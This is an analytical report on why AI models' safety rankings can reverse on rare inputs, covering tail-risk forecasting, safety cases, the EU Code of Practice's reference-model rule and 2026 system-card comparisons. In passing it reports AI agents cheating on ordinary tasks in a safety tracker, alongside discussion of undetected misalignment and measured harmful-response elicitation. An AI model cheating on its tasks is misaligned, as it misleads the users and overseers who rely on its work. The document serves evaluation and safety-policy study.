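| Number of queries | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 million |
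| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 63,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 1 million | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 100 million | 1 in 2.4 | 1 in 92 |

In 1,000 queries, model X looks a million times safer than model Y. The ranking reverses at about 30,000 queries, and in 100 million, model Y is almost 40 times safer. This happens because model Y has more queries with a modest risk, while model X has a few with a very high risk.

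A test with 1,000 queries per model would be too small to establish which model is safer over 100 million. A tester could in principle predict the crossing from the difference between the two lines' slopes, but the standard error of a slope fitted to ten points is roughly √(2/10), or 45% of its value, even if the tail is exactly straight. The slopes of X and Y differ by a factor of three, which is less than two standard errors. The forecast would also extend 100,000 times beyond the test, much further than the extrapolations that Jones and colleagues checked.

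Their paper compares two models as writers of attacks rather than ranking deployed models by safety in this way. A tester with a fixed budget wants the single most effective query, and can buy either many queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer from the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. They were right 79% of the time when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, so forecasts of this quality can distinguish tails that are very different but not ones that are similar.

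### Measured changes in order

Two studies from 2026 found rank reversals in real models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models and sampled 10,000 responses per request from each model. When the models always produced their most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With few random samples per request, Llama gave a harmful response to fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples. After 10,000, Llama had responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

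The later gap is clearly larger than sampling error, but Llama's early lead may not be, because so few requests had produced a harmful response by then. The other three models kept the same ranks, with Llama-3.2-1B the least safe and Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B the safest at both the start and end of the experiment.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often a model fails by giving an answer of 20,000 tokens or more. They start with 1,000 random prompts, keep the tenth that produce the longest answers, and generate variations of those prompts. They repeat this until enough answers reach 20,000 tokens, then multiply the shares kept in each round by the share of the final set that reaches the limit. If two rounds each keep a tenth and 13% of the final set reaches the limit, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.13, or 0.13%.

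The next table covers the seven open models that gave answers this long less than 10% of the time when all received prompts from the same source.

| Model | Length that 10% of answers exceed (tokens) | Answers of 20,000 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7,070 | 7.2% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 2,035 | 0.13% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,839 | 9.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,425 | 1.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1,336 | 1.6% |
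| Nemotron Nano 9B | 637 | 0.93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 330 | 0.39% |

Six of the 21 model pairs change order between the two columns, for a tau of 0.43. Five of them involve Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, and the sixth is Mistral-7B and Qwen3.8-27B. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning's moderately long answers are three times as long as those of Nemotron Nano 9B, but it is only about one-seventh as likely to pass 20,000 tokens.

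These prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a random rule, not real requests, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in ordinary use. A different rule raised Nemotron-3.5-Lightning's figure fivefold. The comparison still shows that a model's behaviour in its worst 10% of answers can poorly predict its behaviour in the worst 0.1%.

### When the tail does not continue

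The forecasts of Jones and colleagues rest on two assumptions. The first is that the line fitted to the highest test scores continues to much rarer queries. The lengths of Qwen3-14B's answers show how such an assumption can fail. A tenth of the answers exceed 330 tokens and a hundredth exceed 562, so extending a straight line from those figures would predict practically no answers of 20,000 tokens. About one in 250 reaches that length, probably because the model occasionally gets stuck in a loop, with no sign of this in its ordinary answers.

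The second assumption is that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones. This may not hold, because users may change what they ask after release and attackers adapt to a model's defences. Even if it does hold, a random sample can miss rare queries. If one query in 10,000 belongs to an especially risky kind, a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100 million queries will contain about 10,000. Two models could have identical test results and differ greatly on those 10,000.

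Small changes in wording can shift the probability of a harmful response by several powers of ten. Angell and colleagues found that this often happened when they had another AI model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%.

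They estimated such small probabilities by importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model to make harmful responses more likely, sampled from the copy, and weighted each response by how much less likely it was under the original model. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using its own method to estimate elicitation probabilities precisely, then using those estimates as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

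Angell and colleagues also accurately predicted the highest risk among unseen queries, using 30% of their rewordings to predict the other 70%. This was easier than forecasting for new users, because the unseen set was little more than twice as large as the test set and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the line-fitting method on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. For 11 models, they measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores among 44 prompts and compared the forecast with results from larger sets. At the set size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of between 5 (Gemma 3 1B) and 246 (Gemma 3 27B).

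The factors vary so much that the forecasts could easily rank two models in the wrong order. A developer who cited them in a safety argument would understate the risk of some models far more than others. Model size did not predict the error. The test sets were smaller than those of Jones and colleagues, which may have made the errors worse. The errors also depend on the behaviour being measured. Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts and other scores, such as the length or toxicity of a response, and found that the forecasts were too high on average, probably because those scores have an upper limit that a straight line does not account for.

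Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting formula can succeed when a model's results on common inputs poorly predict its results on rare ones. They therefore trained the models so that the line would fit their tails. In an artificial game in which a model must not reveal a password, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also made the worst leaks far less likely. The first attempts on the toxic prompts ruined the models, which mostly replied with asterisks. A gentler version left ordinary replies almost unchanged and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, with better forecasts on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The training requires scores from large sets of the kinds of input expected later, so it cannot correct for a kind of failure nobody has thought to include.

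## Safety cases that rest on average scores or rankings

The decision to release a model can rest on a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an argument, set out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport began to write safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on the practice of following fixed design rules. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points to a growing body of work that applies such methods to the most capable AI models, because in some uses their failure could kill people.

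Safety cases for AI models draw much of their evidence from benchmarks, which mostly measure performance on typical inputs. If the models rank differently on rare inputs, a safety case can fail even though every score in it is correct.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case has four parts, according to Buhl and colleagues. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which they hold. The system counts as unsafe until the arguments show otherwise.

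Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is for the model to have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The evidence includes capability tests, a report by outside testers, and a forecast of how far better prompts and software could improve the model after release. The safety case allows for a year of such improvements, and the developer must write a new one once the model improves by more than that.

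Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues accept that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes three stages: research, use by staff, and release to outside users. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI may withhold a release if the evidence falls short, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*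 (2026). The company publishes its test results in a system card, and outside organisations also test the most capable models.

In a safety review, evidence from typical inputs can support a claim that the model cannot do something dangerous, that it fails rarely enough, or that it is no more capable than a model already judged safe. Only the last claim needs a ranking, but the other two often rest on average scores.

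### Claims that a model cannot do something

*Safety Cases* (2024) gives a standard form for what it calls an inability argument. A red team, playing the part of attackers, lists ways people or the model itself could cause unacceptable harm. The team then designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out any of the listed plans. The developer fine-tunes the model on these tasks and shows that it still fails. The argument also assumes that fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's abilities, that the model will not gain the missing abilities during use, and that the red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as real users are.

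An average score on the proxy tasks can hide a dangerous ability. A model that scores 10% on 100 tasks might have a one in ten chance of completing each task, or it might always complete ten of them and fail the rest. An attacker needs only one plan that works, so the developer has to report the tasks separately.

A model can also score low because of how a test is set up. GPT-5.4, for example, solved at most 11% of the problems in an esoteric programming language at first, but almost all of them once it could edit files and run programs without limit. Anyone who based a safety case on the earlier result would have mistaken a lack of tools for a lack of ability. An allowance for better software, like the one in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, would have kept the argument sound only if it covered an improvement that large.

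### Claims that failures are rare enough

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 requests at random from ordinary use and the model handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean test of n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 requests, the bound is about 0.1%. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 100,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses would require about 300 million tests without a failure.

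The objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is much stricter. Suppose the model receives 100 million requests a year and one failure in a million leads to an event that kills 1,000 people. To keep the chance of such an event below one in ten million per year, the failure rate would have to be below one in a billion, and the developer would need about 3 billion tests without a failure to show this. Random testing alone cannot support such an objective. The sketch uses an inability argument instead.

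A test with no failures can also miss a whole type of request. If a type occurs once in 10,000 requests, a random sample of 3,000 requests has a 74% chance of containing none (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). Suppose the model always fails on this type and never on anything else. Its overall failure rate is then 0.01%, or 10,000 failures in 100 million requests. The 0.1% bound is correct and stays correct as long as people use the model as they did when the developer drew the sample.

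If the developer then opens the service to a new group of users and the type grows to one request in 100, the same model will fail on 1% of requests. That is ten times the bound, or a million failures in 100 million uses. The bound here stops holding once the type makes up more than one request in 1,000. In general, if a type makes up a share s of ordinary use and the model fails on a fraction f of it, 3,000 tests without a failure show only that s × f is below about 0.001, so when s is 0.0001, f could be as high as 100%.

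Small numbers of failures are also poor evidence for ranking models. If two models have the same failure rate and take tests of equal length, each failure is equally likely to come from either. Five failures will then all come from the same model about 6% of the time, so a result of five failures to none does not clearly show which model is safer.

An average over different situations can also hide a high failure rate in a few of them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. A model that cheated 8% of the time in every scenario would get this result, but so would one that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, a user whose work resembled one of those two scenarios would face a cheating rate more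 than 12 times the average.

### The European rule on similarly safe models

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter covers "systemic" risks, which include help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over a model.

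For each of these risks, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" only if its scores on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability if it does not materially increase the risk.

The Code adds two other conditions for the new model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause the harm. There must also be no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially higher, and no other reasonable grounds to think it is higher.

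The reference model must also either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report submitted to the EU's AI Office. The developer must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and the Code presumes this if the developer built it. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The comparison also needs a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the steps it skipped for the new model.

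The status excuses the developer from having outside experts evaluate the new model for that risk, giving outside evaluators free access after release, and publishing a summary of the model's safety report. The developer must still justify the comparison in the report. These exemptions save work when the comparison is sound, but outside evaluators are the people most likely to try a rare input that the developer's benchmarks leave out.

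The word "all" makes the benchmark condition much stricter than a ranking by average score. If errors were independent and there were no margin of error, two equally capable models would pass it on ten benchmarks in only about 1 in 1,000 comparisons. A new model that is better at recalling obscure facts would fail if one of the benchmarks tested those facts separately, but it could pass if they made up 1% of a larger benchmark, because each benchmark score is an average.

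The Code also requires developers to protect their models against theft, but it exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the worse model. That reasoning fails if the lower-ranked model is better at the rare task the thief cares about. The exemption does not specify which tests establish inferiority, and it requires no minimum margin. A cautious developer would read it as requiring the model to be inferior at every dangerous capability.

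### The argument step by step

A safety case that relies only on benchmark scores to compare two models needs these premises:

1. The reference model's risk of helping someone to cause a certain harm is acceptable.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark.
3. A model that scores no higher on those benchmarks is no better at any step needed to cause the harm.
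4. The new model's safeguards, tendencies and users are no worse.
5. A model that is no better at any of the steps, and no worse in these other respects, poses no greater risk.

If all five premises are true, the new model's risk is acceptable. A rank reversal on rare inputs makes premise 3 false, because that premise assumes models rank in the same order on every step towards the harm as they do on the benchmarks. The benchmark scores are still correct, so rechecking them will not reveal the mistake.

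Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful project takes four steps of ordinary reasoning and one obscure fact. The steps succeed or fail independently.

| | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on each reasoning step | 95% | 85% |
| Recall of the obscure fact | 2% | 30% |
| Success on the whole project | 1.6% | 15.7% |
| Score on a benchmark with 1% obscure questions | 94.1% | 84.5% |

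The new model scores almost 10 points lower on the benchmark but is almost ten times as likely to complete the project. The reference model was safe because it lacked the fact, but the benchmark score mostly reflected its reasoning.

This pattern could arise if the reference model were small and recent and the new model were much larger but weaker at reasoning, since recall of obscure facts depends mainly on size. If instead the reference model were large and old and the new model were small, the same reversal would make the new model safer than its scores suggest. Many comparisons under the Code are probably harmless in this way, because developers often release small models that rank below their earlier large ones. Web search could reduce the difference between the models if the missing fact is online.

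The Code's condition on known differences should catch the dangerous case, because a developer knows the sizes of its own models. It is less likely to catch a reversal caused by an unusual archive in the training data, and it does not cover a reversal that nobody knows about. In image recognition, researchers had to search through the answers of hundreds of models to find hidden subsets on which the better models did worse.

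Refusals can lower a model's score, as they may have done for Claude Sonnet 4 on Li's benchmark of obscure facts, so a more cautious model could look less knowledgeable than it is. The Code requires developers to bring out a model's full abilities in evaluations, for example by fine-tuning or better prompts. A dangerous fact poses a risk if a determined user could get it from the model, and a score that rewards caution is a poor measure of that risk.

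### How much lower the score should be

The correlation between benchmark scores and a rare capability determines how much lower the new model's score has to be. Suppose both are normally distributed across models, with a correlation of ρ, and that the new model scores d standard deviations below the reference model on the benchmark. The expected gap in the rare capability is ρd. Each model's capability varies around the value expected from its score with a variance of 1 − ρ², so the gap between the two models varies with twice that variance. The chance that the new model is better at the rare capability is therefore

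Φ(−ρd / √(2(1 − ρ²)))

The next table gives this chance for three correlations. The correlation of 0.6 is the one calculated earlier for a rare task on which developers' preparation varies as much as general ability does.

| Correlation | Equal scores | New model 0.5 SD lower | New model 1 SD lower | Gap needed to reduce the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 4% | under 0.1% | 0.5 SD |
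| 0.9 | 50% | 23% | 7% | 1.1 SD |
| 0.6 | 50% | 40% | 30% | 3.1 SD |

When the new model and the reference model have equal scores, the new model is as likely as not to be better at the rare capability, however high the correlation is (short of 1). Equal scores satisfy the Code's benchmark condition, so meeting it gives little assurance about which model is better at a rare capability unless the new model scores well below the reference model.

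A high correlation makes a large difference in the rare capability less likely. When two models have equal scores, the typical gap in that capability is about 0.3 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.98 and 1.1 for a correlation of 0.6. The calculation treats the models as a random pair, but models that share a developer, a design and most of their training data should differ less. This is a good reason for the Code to cover known differences as well as scores.

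### Comparisons with earlier models in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model with two earlier ones, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but did not reach the capability level set for new ones. It reached this conclusion partly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that level.

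The point about weaknesses is stronger than the point about overall similarity. If making a new weapon requires several abilities and a model lacks one of them, it cannot do the work alone, even if rankings on the other abilities reverse. This argument depends on whether the missing ability is necessary and whether a user could supply it.

The same card describes Opus 5.5's performance on tests of harmful requests and user wellbeing as "broadly comparable" to that of Opus 5. In longer conversations, however, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and on influence operations. An average alone would have hidden these differences, but Anthropic reported the topics separately, so a reader concerned about surveillance can see that the overall comparison is too favourable.

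Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that experience with earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment (a tendency to act against the developer's intentions) unlikely in the models it covers. This argument assumes that the new models resemble the earlier ones, though it doesn't rely on a capability ranking. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

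A short record of earlier models is also weak statistical evidence. If ten earlier models had no such problem and each was an independent draw from the same distribution, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next model has the problem would be 26%. Successive models don't meet either condition, so this figure is only a rough guide. Anthropic supports the claim with three other arguments, based on deliberately adversarial training, the process used to train the models, and tests of their alignment. The conclusion could therefore still hold without the argument from experience.

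### Which repairs answer which failures

A developer can repair most of these arguments, but each repair deals with particular problems.

| Problem | Most direct repair |
|---|---|
| The order changes on a known rare capability | Test that capability directly, against a fixed threshold |
| The score is low because of refusals, poor prompts or missing tools | Fine-tune the model and give it the tools that users will have |
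| A known type of request is too rare for a random test | Collect examples of that type |
| The mix of requests changes after release | Monitor the mix and set a limit at which the argument lapses |
| Nobody has thought of the rare input | Safety margins, open-ended testing and monitoring |

Absolute thresholds remove the need for a ranking. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. (In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).)

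OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That judgement doesn't depend on whether Astra beats another model. Showing that a model has reached such a threshold is easier than showing that it hasn't, because a few successful attacks can establish the ability, while failed attempts may only mean that the testers didn't find the right inputs.

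A fixed threshold still has the weaknesses of an average if it is set on an average score. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when models reach agreed limits. Perplexity is an average over many words, and two compressed models had similar rises in perplexity but very different losses of rare definitions. The other tests would have to cover any rare capabilities that matter for the limit.

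A small number of targeted tests can cover input types missing from the original test set. If the model passes 300 tests of the type that occurs once in 10,000 requests, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that type is below about 1%. Even if the type later grew to one request in 100, it would add at most about 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Finding 300 examples by random sampling would take about 3 million requests, so the developer has to write or search for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from October, includes separate evaluations of challenging prompts and of cases that users had flagged. Such tests cover only types that somebody has already encountered or thought of.

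Safety margins give some protection against types of rare input that nobody has imagined. Suppose a rare capability becomes dangerous at one standard deviation above the reference model's level. A new model with the same benchmark score has about a 5% chance of exceeding the dangerous level if the correlation is 0.9, and about a 19% chance if it is 0.6. Measuring this margin requires testing the reference model on the rare capability, and a developer who has done that could run the same test on the new model. For capabilities that nobody has tested, developers have to judge how wide the margin should be. It should be wider when a missed danger would do far more harm than an unnecessary delay, as with warnings of record heat. Forecasts of the highest risks can help developers choose a margin but can't replace it, because the forecasts' errors differ too much between models.

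Monitoring after release is the best protection against a change in use. The Code requires developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for release would no longer hold. In the example of 3,000 clean tests, a developer who knew of the rare type could state that the argument lapses when that type exceeds one request in 1,000, and then track its share. Monitoring also gives far more data than testing. At a million requests a day, a model that fails on one request in 10,000 fails 100 times a day. If users report one failure in 100, the developer has a 99.9% chance of receiving at least one report within a week.

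This works for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible, such as bad advice that a later message can correct. It does little against an event with 1,000 deaths, because the first report would come after the harm. For such a risk, the developer needs to test the dangerous capability directly, with a safety margin, before release.
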